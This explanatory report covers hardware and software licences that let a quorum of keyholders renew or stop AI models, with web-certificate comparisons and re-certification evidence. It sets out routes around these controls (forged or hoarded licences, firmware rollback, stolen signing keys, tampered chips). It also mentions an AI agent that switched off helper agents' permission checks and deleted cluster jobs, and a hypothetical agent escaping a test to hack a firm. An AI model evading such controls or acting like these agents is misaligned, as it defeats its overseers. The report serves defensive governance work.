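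Under this procedure, an employee's access to the weights requires approval from more than one person and later expires, but the model keeps answering customers after it does. Applying the same rule to the servers, which also need access to the weights, would be a fairly small technical step. Their access could lapse every 30 days unless a quorum renewed it. The obstacle is probably commercial, because a lapse would take a paid service offline.

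Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still listed two-person approval, alongside a rule that holders of privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that these protections are meant to stop. That term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so it includes the employees who use the two-person procedure. Requiring a colleague's approval makes a stolen account less useful to an outsider, but this is weak evidence that the procedure would stop a determined employee.

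Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of the document, reports that two-person approval is still among its ten listed controls. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

An incident in the same report shows why fail-closed design matters. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against dangerous biological content were off for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors, whose workers rate the model's answers. During that time, about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, and nobody noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. A later review of the stored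 conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

A model works without its filter, so a missing filter causes no obvious fault. If a key-release service breaks, the model cannot start, and the company will find out quickly. This is the reason to put a licence check where the system cannot run without it. But a check that causes outages also gives engineers a reason to build a way round it. In another incident from the August report, old instructions led an AI agent to launch helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster.

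Encrypting a model also leaves the hardware usable, so a company whose licence has lapsed could load another model onto the same chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that attestation makes it hard to lie about which software a chip has run but does not stop the owner from running different software. To prevent that, the chip itself must require a valid licence to operate.

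### Licences in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how an update to firmware, the low-level software inside a device, could make existing AI chips depend on licences. Earlier reports by Aarne, Kulp and their colleagues had outlined this mechanism, which is called offline licensing because a chip needs no network connection to use it. Someone can carry the licence to the machine as a small file.

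The licence file names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a quantity of use. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence and checks that the licence names that chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, grants a sensible quantity, and has a signature that matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the quantity to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

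Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip that ticks between 1.5 and 2 billion times a second would use them up in six to eight days.

The design needs three hardware features, because the chip's owner may want to cheat:

- *Firmware verification.* The chip loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Otherwise the owner could load a version without the licence check.
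- *Rollback protection.* The chip stores the lowest firmware version that it will accept, and this number can only rise. Otherwise the owner could go back to genuine firmware from before the check existed.
- *Secure permanent memory.* The chip needs a record of used licences that survives a restart and that the owner cannot edit. Otherwise one licence would last forever.

Based on NVIDIA's public documentation, Petrie thinks the H100 has all three. The memory may be scarce, though. A chip can keep a tamper-resistant record by burning tiny single-use fuses, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds might be spare. If each weekly licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last just under two years. A regulator could issue larger licences less often. Alternatively, the chip could send out a new random number each time it starts and accept only a licence containing that number, so it wouldn't need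 the record.

Firmware's main attraction is speed. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips already sold could receive it as an update. Owners would have reason to decline the update, so Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty and of permission to buy more chips. The regulator could then use an attestation to confirm that the chip can no longer run the old firmware.

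Firmware can also return control to a single keyholder. Suppose that three of five regulators must sign each licence, and the manufacturer's key signs the firmware that checks those licences. Anyone who obtains that key, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can release firmware that doesn't require the regulators' signatures. An honest mistake could have a similar effect, because a flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners never installed the correction. To keep control divided, a government would have to divide control over firmware updates as well as licences.

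### Security blocks in the chip's circuits

Petrie's off-switch design of September 2025 moves the check from firmware into the chip's wiring and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy, a security block, works independently and goes through the same exchange:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number 128 bits long. The chip's ordinary electronics collect the numbers from all the blocks and pass them to the owner, who sends them to the authorising parties.
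3. If those parties approve, they sign a licence for that particular number and return it.
4. The block uses the public key in its wiring to check that the signature is genuine and that the licence matches the number it sent out.
5. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block lets through.
7. At zero, the block halts the piece of essential logic under its control.

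The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block every day for five years, about 36 trillion old licences would exist. The chance that a new random number matched any of them would be roughly one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

Essential logic is a small operation that the chip cannot work without, such as addition. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The block contains this switch, so an attacker cannot just cut the block out. The data would have nowhere to go, and a chip with a few thousand switches that don't work produces nonsense.

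The blocks take up very little space. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and the remaining parts bring a block to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie argues that this reverses the usual odds in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. Here the attacker must disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them, then do the same on thousands more chips, because a handful of unlocked chips is too few to run a very large AI system. The aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

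The argument is strong against an attacker who has to work on one block at a time. Ansari notes as a weakness that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. A more serious problem is common-cause failure within the chip. Ten thousand copies of the same circuit share the same design and rely on the same signing key, so a design flaw or the theft of that key would defeat them all at once.

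Every block on a chip needs its own licence, so a data centre with 10,000 such chips would need 100 million signatures at each renewal, too many for the keyholders to approve individually. They would instead make one decision and have their computers produce the signatures, so whoever controlled those computers would share the keyholders' power.

Power cuts also become more serious, because every allowance returns to zero when the power goes. A brief failure at night would leave the whole data centre waiting for new licences. The keyholders' signing systems would have to work at all hours, or the operator would need a backup power supply that never failed.

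The random numbers also have to leave the building. Petrie estimates the traffic at about 10 kilobytes, which is consistent with a chip that has somewhat under a thousand blocks; a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The operator of a deliberately isolated data centre may worry that someone could hide secrets in even this tiny amount of data. The objection is plausible, since Anthropic plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

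Finally, the blocks cannot detect which model is running. In the fictional case, the licence contained the model's fingerprint. A licence for a security block contains only an answer to a random number, so a licensed chip will run an approved model, an altered one or a weather simulation. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work, and until those exist the keyholders would need other evidence of what is running. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining firmware licences with attestation, so that a chip receives its next licence only after auditors have seen proof of what it did under the last one. The same arrangement would work with security blocks. The hardware would enforce the expiry, but people would have to enforce the choice of model by withholding the next licence, so an unapproved model could run until the current licence expired.

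### A processor that can check the model

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposed device that could check both the licence and the workload. Petrie and colleagues describe two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else, so all data and instructions pass through it. The secure enclosure is a tamper-proof casing around the chip and the processor.

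Because the guarantee processor can run any program, its rules can be much more specific than "stop at zero". It could carry out all four checks from the fictional data centre, including the check of the model's fingerprint. It could also require a licence only for very large training runs, or only for models that lack a certain safeguard. A quorum could control changes to the rules.

Under a second form of expiry in the proposal, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update, say every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. The authorities could shorten or lengthen that interval as circumstances changed. An owner who refused updates to keep old, lenient rules would end up with a blocked chip.

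If someone interferes with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside, so the chip can no longer prove what it is or what it has run. A stricter version would also blow thousands of microscopic fuses and ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Such enclosures exist for small security devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products from IBM and a firm called Private Machines held the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. Where inspectors can visit, Petrie and Aarne suggest a cheaper casing that only shows signs of tampering. Ansari considers that the right standard for international agreements, by analogy with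 the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use.

FlexHEG concentrates trust in one small processor. That makes the processor easier to protect and audit, especially if its design is public, but Ansari objects that it creates a single point of failure. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose fitting three processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, which is a two-of-three quorum in hardware. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2%, and about 5% if regulation required it.

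Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the processor into all leading chip designs, and that the old chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the whole change would have taken 3.7 to 7.9 years, ending between about the beginning of 2029 and the beginning of 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, before the largest data centres were full of chips without it, so they looked for parts that engineers could swap on existing machines. They favour the network card, which carries the traffic between servers and can therefore monitor most of what a large model does. Amazon already fits its own network cards.

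### Counting time or counting work

The licence in the fictional data centre ends at noon on day 60. A chip can enforce that deadline only if it has a reliable clock, because an owner who could set the clock back could extend the licence indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne therefore list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for FlexHEG. Both of Petrie's designs avoid the problem by metering use, so the chip only has to keep a count and does not need to track the date.

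Unlike a licence with a fixed end date, a licence metered by use lasts longer when the system is used less. If it covers 30 days of continuous work and customers keep the system busy only half the time, it lasts 60 days, and the keyholders examine the system half as often. This makes some sense, since a little-used system has fewer chances to do harm. But the reasons to reconsider a system often come from outside it, such as when researchers discover a new weakness, and these can arise however little the system is used.

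Metered licences also stay valid until they are used, so an owner who expected the regulator to become stricter could save them up and carry on for months after approvals stopped. Petrie proposes demanding proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting more. The later design with random numbers makes hoarding even harder, because a licence works only as the response to a number that the block has just produced. An operator could combine the two methods by putting a calendar date in the software that loads the model and a meter in the chip.

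When its licence runs out, a chip can either stop completely or keep running slowly. A RAND report, which Ansari discusses, proposes letting an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has similarly sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays. Running slowly would let an owner whose renewal went astray save work and diagnose the fault. But an owner with 10,000 unlicensed chips would still have the combined power of 100 normal ones, which is enough to run many capable models.

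### What could defeat the hardware

One of the three broad classes of attack on hardware checks is physical attack, in which the attacker interferes with a chip they possess. Firmware is the most vulnerable to this. Petrie concedes that the 2024 design would not withstand it, though the attack might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Security blocks and sealed enclosures are meant to make such attacks harder and more expensive.

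Supply-chain tampering happens while a chip is being designed, manufactured or delivered. Someone might weaken the check so that certain buyers can ignore it, or add a hidden switch that lets a foreign government turn off the buyer's chips. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to see whether they match it. The FlexHEG proposals require public designs partly so that states that distrust each other could each do the audit.

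Broken cryptography is the worst of the three, because an attacker would need no access to the chips. If someone found a practical way to work out a private key from its public key, they could sign valid licences for every chip that relied on that key. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature method that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

If a signature method becomes insecure, a server's operator can install a different one. Nobody can alter the public key or the checking circuit in a security block's silicon, so changing the method would mean replacing the hardware. The designers must choose a method years before the chip goes on sale, and it has to remain secure for as long as anyone uses the chip. Programmable devices only reduce the problem, because they too need a fixed method for checking that their first piece of firmware is genuine.

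Choosing a quantum-resistant method is sensible, but these methods are newer and research on them is still developing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain problems in structured lattices, the branch of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-DSA but expects the attack to improve. NIST replied on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards. A company that runs ML-DSA on servers can wait for further results, but a chip designer has to commit to a method.

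In the mixture of algorithms that Petrie recommends, some blocks would therefore use no public-key cryptography. One variant relies on a secret key that the block shares with the authorising party. In another, which uses no cryptography, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the authorising party a copy. Each month the block selects 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. After five years and about 100 licences, at most half of the bits would be known. A forger would still have to guess about 25 of the 50, which would take about a year at one attempt a second.

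Unlike the main design, both variants store secrets on the chip that a thief could look for. Petrie would limit the damage by giving each block different secrets. Mixing kinds of block forces a forger to defeat several of them, but, as with a five-of-five quorum, the rightful authorities must also be able to satisfy every kind. If they lost the key for one kind, those blocks would halt and the chip would be useless, even though all the other licences were valid.

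### What engineers have built

The parts nearest to the model already exist, while the parts that would bind an unwilling owner remain on paper.

| Enforcement point | What the licence can name | Who could get round it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a server | A model | Anyone who controls the server | Easy to build |
| Encrypted weights | A model and a machine | Anyone with an unencrypted copy | Components available, without a licence check |
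| Firmware | A chip | Anyone who can sign firmware as the manufacturer | Design |
| Security blocks | One block's random number | Anyone who can forge signatures or alter the chip's design | Design |
| Guarantee processor | A model, a chip or a kind of computation | Anyone who can approve its updates or defeat the enclosure | Design, with a prototype of one part |

Petrie and Aarne report that the prototype in the last row is a FlexHEG device that measures a chip's power consumption in detail. Power use is difficult to fake and can reveal what sort of work a chip is doing. The device therefore tests how a guarantee processor might monitor a chip, but not how it would stop one.

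In an April 2026 survey, Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Off-switches in chips are on the third step, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread enough to matter. Existing chips contain counters that record how much computation they perform, and a regulator could adapt these sooner. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for finding faults and the owner can access them through the firmware.

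Approval by several parties gets the lowest grade. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which a large training run starts only after all required parties have signed. Ansari says a designer would still have to settle how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay their approval adds, and what the machines should do when a signatory does not answer in time.

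## How long each permission should last

The fictional company's operating licence lasts 30 days, but a server or chip could also enforce a limit of an hour or a year. A long licence can leave a system running after its keyholders have lost confidence in it, while a short one makes the system more likely to stop just because a keyholder was unavailable to renew it.

If a licence lasts for a time T, the system can run for up to T after the keyholders decide to stop it. If that decision is equally likely to fall at any point in the period, the average wait is T/2. But a three-of-five quorum needs three signatures at every renewal, and at every renewal too few keyholders may be available. In the earlier example, where each keyholder had a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of finding no quorum was 0.86%. If b is that chance and m is the number of renewals in a year, the chance of at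 least one accidental lapse is

$$1-(1-b)^m$$

| Licence lasts | Renewals a year | Signatures a year | Average wait after a decision to stop | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 1,095 | 12 hours | 96% |
| 7 days | 52 | 156 | 3.5 days | 36% |
| 30 days | 12 | about 36 | 15 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 4 | 12 | 45 days | 3.4% |
| 1 year | 1 | 3 | 6 months | 0.86% |

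The last column assumes that there is no grace period and that each renewal succeeds or fails independently. Daily renewals would not be independent, because three keyholders who are ill on Monday will probably still be ill on Tuesday. The missed days would come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate lapses than the table implies, but each would last longer.

The average wait also depends on when keyholders look at the system. If they examine it only when a renewal is due, any decision to stop it will usually come just before the licence expires, and most of the delay will come before they notice the problem. For example, a fault that appears on day 31 would go unexamined until the company sends its next file of evidence on day 50.

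A rough calculation shows how the two costs balance. Suppose that keyholders decide to stop a system λ times a year, that each extra day of running does harm worth D, and that each renewal costs R, including staff time and the risk of an accidental stop. With T in days, the yearly cost is λDT/2 + 365R/T, which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{730\,R}{\lambda D}}$$

If a renewal costs $10,000, the keyholders stop a system once every five years, and each extra day that system runs does $1 million of harm, the best period between renewals is about six days. These figures are invented, but for any figures the best period is proportional to the square root of the renewal cost divided by the daily harm. If the harm were a hundred times greater, or renewals a hundred times cheaper, the best period would be only ten times shorter, at about 14 hours.

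Some harm happens too fast for any licence period to prevent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires overseers to be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the system can carry it out, which may take an AI agent only seconds. It proposes slowing the agent down, or holding back its outputs, until the overseers catch up.

### How web certificates became shorter

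A secure website presents a certificate, a signed file in which an organisation called a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to the site's domain name. A visitor's browser shows a warning if the certificate has expired. Website operators have therefore dealt with expiring permissions for many years, and certificate lifetimes keep getting shorter.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, first allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) will reduce it to 47 days. Apple proposed the change. All four browser makers that voted supported it, as did 25 certificate authorities, while five other authorities abstained. The limit is 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029, according to DigiCert's *How the 199-day limit affects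 reissues, duplicates, and renewals*. DigiCert makes its own certificates a day shorter than the limit to avoid exceeding it by accident.

A certificate records what was true on the day of issue. Afterwards the domain may change hands or a thief may copy the private key. The issuer can then revoke the certificate, but a browser has to check with another server to find out. According to the ballot, these checks slow down web pages and sometimes fail, and issuers do not always revoke certificates on time, but end dates are "incredibly reliable". Petrie makes the same argument for expiring chip licences, but the ballot's version draws on experience with a system in daily use.

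Short lifetimes also make it quicker to abandon a weak signature method, and they reduce the gain from backdating. According to an earlier CA/Browser Forum proposal (2019), some issuers had backdated certificates to escape rules that applied from a certain date. A quorum could backdate an AI licence in the same way to escape a stricter rule, but a short licence would avoid the rule for less time.

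A new limit takes time to have its full effect. Stanford University told its website owners that certificates issued before 15 March 2026 would keep working even if they lasted more than 200 days, so some 398-day certificates will remain valid until April 2027. Similarly, a regulator that switched from yearly to monthly AI licences could wait up to a year for the last yearly licence to expire.

### Automatic renewal

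Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, has issued 90-day certificates since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to push website owners towards automatic renewal, but long enough for those who still renewed by hand. The default was still 90 days in July 2026. It will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 in February 2028.

Website owners can already choose certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that a stolen key can otherwise endanger visitors for up to 90 days. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the six-day certificates its default, because not every owner has automated renewal.

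A program on the website's server usually requests a new certificate when a third of the old one's lifetime is left. *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) says that moving from 90-day to 45-day certificates will double the number of renewal requests each day, because each certificate will be renewed on day 30 instead of day 60. Most owners will not need to do anything, but Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* warns that a program with a fixed instruction to renew every 60 days will let the shorter certificates expire.

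TWCA, one of the abstaining issuers, accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought that cutting them from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement that Helme reproduces in *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA said it saw no way to show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carried, and feared that owners who could not automate renewal would give up encryption altogether. This objection is even stronger for AI, because an operator who finds renewal too burdensome could move an openly released model to machines that don't check for a licence.

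### Separate clocks for people and machines

Web certificate renewal can be automated because it requires no judgement. A program proves that it controls the domain, for example by placing a code on the website, and the issuer's computer checks the code. Deciding whether an AI model is still fit to run requires judgement, so keyholders cannot simply automate their signatures to cope with daily renewals.

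The certificate rules offer a solution, because they set different time limits for different checks. By 2029, an issuer will be able to rely on a check of who controls a domain for at most 10 days, but it will be able to rely on other identity checks, such as those on the organisation behind the site, for up to 398 days. One slow check of an organisation can therefore support about eight successive 47-day certificates.

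An AI system could use the same arrangement. Suppose the quorum signs an approval that lasts 90 days and names an automatic issuing service. Each day the service gives every machine a 24-hour licence, and the enforcement point checks both the approval and the licence. The keyholders make four decisions a year and produce 12 signatures in total. If they change their minds, they tell the service to stop issuing licences, and the machines stop within a day instead of running until the approval expires, which would take 45 days on average.

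The daily licence must never outlast the approval behind it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a general rule for AI agents. Every permission has a finite lifetime, which an agent can shorten but not extend when it passes the permission to another agent. Chandra and colleagues also separate a slow loop, in which people decide on a licence, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces it without contacting them. The internet's root key already follows a similar pattern, with quarterly ceremonies that produce signatures lasting 21 days each.

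However, the issuing service is a new target, because anyone who steals its key can issue daily licences until the 90-day approval ends. Stopping the system early also requires an active order, as with a kill switch, although the order goes to the service and does not have to reach the machines. An independent party should run the service, because if the company ran it, the company could ignore the order and the wait would again be up to 90 days.

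A failure of the service would stop every machine within a day. Petrie recommends that chip licences last for several days, so that operators have time to restore communications by satellite or carry the licences in on a storage device. The service could issue three-day licences every day, which would let the machines keep running through a two-day failure. A decision to stop would then take up to three days to take full effect.

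Some events should end an approval early. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, a tool's approval lapses after certain changes unless the applicant shows that it still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on this standard to propose that AI governance documents state which events require a new review, how long the documents remain valid if no such event occurs, and who must start the review. For the fictional model, approval could end after 90 days or when the company connects the model to new tools, whichever comes first. The weakness is that the company would usually report the event itself, and doing so would interrupt its own service.

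*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent carries out a long task, a permission with an expiry date can remain valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through and force a new approval. Its suggestions include limiting how many times the agent can use a permission and tying the permission to one task.

### Limits on time and limits on computation

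A licence can also end after a set amount of work rather than a set time, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. Which limit keyholders should choose depends on the risk they want to limit.

A computation limit caps how much a system can do between two approvals, so it is useful against harm that grows with use. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a licence for ten million answers will let through about ten dangerous ones, whether customers use it up in a week or a year. A computation limit also suits training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving chips a quota of arithmetic operations, so that nobody could finish a training run above a certain size without a further licence, which the authorities could refuse if the risks had grown.

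A time limit caps how old the keyholders' evidence can become, however little customers use the system. It also lets everyone know the renewal date in advance. Under a computation limit, the date depends on how much customers use the system. If an allowance normally lasts 30 days and demand triples, the system stops on day 10, when usage is highest.

Regulators would also have to choose what to count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory among the candidates, and notes that counting several would make tampering harder. Petrie chose clock cycles for the firmware design because they most closely measure time in use, which is simple to regulate. How much each licence should allow is still an open research question.

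The licence that Chandra and colleagues propose has both an expiry date and a computation budget, which seems the best choice for a hosted model. If the budget covered twice the normal demand, the licence would usually last until its expiry date, which the keyholders could plan for, but a sudden, unexplained surge in use would still end it early.

### An expiry that stopped a phone network

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, mobile data failed across the British network O2. The regulator Ofcom's report, *O2 network outage* (2019), traces the failure to a security certificate that expired at that minute. The equipment maker Ericsson had written the certificate directly into software that manages phones' connections to the network, and the software failed when the certificate expired.

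The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers and customers of other companies that use its network. The same fault hit SoftBank in Japan, and iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that tens of millions of subscribers across the two networks lost mobile data. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirmed that an expired certificate was the main issue.

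O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but the cause was so unusual that finding a fix took about 12 hours. Engineers then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had met its legal obligations. Nobody had told O2 that the certificate existed, and its tests of new software were not designed to find one.

An AI operator would at least know that its licence had an end date. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip without a valid licence also sends an error message identifying the problem, which could save hours of diagnosis. But machines with the same end date will all stop together, as the Ericsson software did. Restarting a large service may then take hours, even after the new licence arrives. Customers would be affected much as they would be by a deliberate shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a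 deliberate shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it.

### Preventing an accidental stop

Renewing early is the easiest protection, because it leaves time for a second attempt if the first fails. Certbot, a widely used renewal program, starts when a third of a certificate's lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to the digital-rights group EFF. If each attempt has a 0.86% chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.007%, and the yearly risk with 12 renewals falls from 10% to 0.09%. Independence is plausible if the attempts are a week apart, but not if a daily licence leaves only a few hours between them.

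Signing early also commits the keyholders for longer. If they sign on day 25 and the new licence runs to day 60, a change of mind on day 26 has no effect for 34 days. If they sign every renewal five days early, the average wait for a change of mind to take effect rises from 15 days to 20. Each new 30-day period could instead start on the day they sign, as it does with web certificates, but they would then have to renew about 15 times a year.

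If the company staggered expiry by dividing its servers into ten groups whose licences end three days apart, one missed renewal would stop only a tenth of the service. But this would take 120 renewals and 360 signatures a year, and the chance of at least one partial lapse would rise to about 65%. A deliberate stop would also be slower, because the last group would always keep running for at least 27 days after the decision.

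A grace period delays deliberate stops too, because the enforcement point receives no signature whether the keyholders refused to sign or missed the deadline. Keyholders could cancel the grace period by sending a signed refusal, but an owner who wanted the extra days could block that message. It is therefore safest to assume that a 30-day licence with three days' grace will let the system run for 33 days, with a warning near the end.

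Reduced service keeps the most important uses going. An unlicensed model might keep answering questions from hospitals but lose access to the tools that let it act on its own. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a category for this, which allows a system to run only under explicit limits on its scope, users and duration while evidence is incomplete. Ansari notes that Anthropic's usage policy already has a milder step, in which the company can slow a customer's access before suspending it.

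Somebody has to decide in advance which uses are safe enough to continue, and if they mistakenly approve a harmful one, the keyholders cannot stop it. The baseline ruleset carries the same risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could cover most popular models. Owners would then need a licence mainly to develop new models, and a lapse would hardly affect ordinary customers.

The company could also fall back on an earlier model that the keyholders approved separately. The older model's licence would need a different end date, or one missed meeting could stop both models. The company would have to pay to keep the older model ready, and customers would get worse answers for a while. This works well if the licence lapsed because the keyholders never managed to meet, but less well if they refused to renew it because researchers had found a new weakness, which the older model may share.

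Finally, a smaller quorum could grant an emergency extension. If two of the five keyholders could extend a licence for three days, the chance of finding too few of them would fall from 0.86% to about 0.05%. But a thief would also need only two keys, and with a 5% chance of stealing each one, the chance of getting enough would rise from 0.12% to 2.3%. Two keyholders could also overrule three who had deliberately refused. The extension should therefore be short, it should not be granted twice in a row, and a signed refusal from three keyholders should cancel it. *R-BED* also requires any exception to have a recorded reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and does not count granting one as new evidence that the system is safe.

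If a lapse happens anyway, the rules for restarting determine how long it lasts. Chandra and colleagues require more support to start an agent than to keep it running, so that it doesn't switch on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly. Suppose an agent needs a margin of 40 units of support over opposition to start and 20 to continue, and it has 30. It can keep running, but if a missed deadline stops it, it cannot start again. A designer who adopts this rule should let a system that lapsed by accident restart at the lower margin, provided the keyholders confirm they had not meant to stop it.

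## What is examined before permission is renewed

Keyholders can renew an operating licence without learning anything new about the system. If three of the five sign on day 25, the servers accept the signatures and the model runs for another month. The renewal proves only that three keyholders still have their keys, answer their messages and have not decided to object. The ceremonies for the internet's root key work this way.

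A check of this kind gives every keyholder a regular date on which to object. Re-certification gives them fresh evidence, without which they could act only on what they happen to have heard.

An enforcement point can't distinguish the two kinds of renewal, because a signature made after a week of study looks the same as one made in ten seconds. Designers could partly address this by putting a fingerprint of the evidence file in the licence, next to the model's fingerprint. The servers could then refuse a licence that cites last month's file, and an investigator could later establish which evidence each keyholder had signed for, though neither measure would prove that a keyholder had read it.

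### The re-certification file

The file that the fictional company sends out on day 20 is hypothetical, but existing laws and laboratories' own practices already call for many of its parts. It begins with proof from the company's servers that the running model is the certified one. A keyholder sends each server a new random number, and the server's protected hardware signs a statement containing that number and fingerprints of the weights and the surrounding software. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old statement. The keyholder checks the signature against the chip maker's records, then compares the fingerprint of the weights with the one in the test report. A copy compressed to save money has a different fingerprint and needs its own tests, because compression can change how a model behaves.

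A keyholder can check a random sample of machines rather than every one. If 50 of 1,000 servers ran the wrong model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Servers that the company left off the list would not be in the sample, so the keyholder also needs an independent count from the data-centre firm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists the amount and location of computing hardware among the things outsiders can verify now or soon.

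The next part covers changes in tools, scale and users, such as new access to customers' email or a hundred times as many users. The company compiles this list from its own records. Scale is the easiest to check, because the data-centre firm knows how many machines the company rents. The board also describes tamper-detecting power meters that engineers could add to existing chips, although these can't show what a chip is computing. A keyholder can check the tools by opening an ordinary customer account and seeing what the model offers to do. Users are harder to check because their identities are confidential, so an auditor would probably have to sample the records on the company's premises.

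Keyholders next examine the results of repeated tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, when testers try to get the most out of it. Safety tests measure how it behaves, including when users try to trick it. The company usually runs both, and outside evaluators may repeat some. Keyholders need the old tests rerun under the same conditions so that they can compare results. Otherwise the company could make a model look less capable by giving it less time or fewer tools. They also need new tests, because the old questions may have leaked into the model's training data.

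The university laboratory could write its own questions and keep them secret. The Scientific Advisory Board explains how confidential computing would make this possible without exposing the model. The evaluator supplies the questions, the developer supplies the model, and both inspect the program that combines them. Each side learns only the final result. The board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack by a state.

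The company draws up the list of incidents from its logs and customers' complaints. A keyholder can compare it with reports from victims, employees and the authorities. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers. The incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, so a state regulator that held a key could compare them with the company's list, but the university laboratory could not.

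The file should also include incidents that fall outside legal definitions of a critical incident. Illinois counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so an incident in which an AI agent broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider a wider definition that would cover a range of loss-of-control incidents.

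An empty incident list may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was recording. When Anthropic's biological filters were off for its feedback vendors, there was no record of what they would have caught. The last part of the file therefore covers the state of the safeguards, including filters, monitoring and the kill switch. The company's safety staff report on them, and a keyholder can test the filters by sending harmless requests that should trigger them. These requests must cover every route into the system, because a test from an ordinary customer account would have missed Anthropic's fault, which affected only the vendors' traffic. The best evidence that the kill switch works is a drill with an outside observer. California's order included the question of whether an independent body should verify such switches on an ongoing basis.

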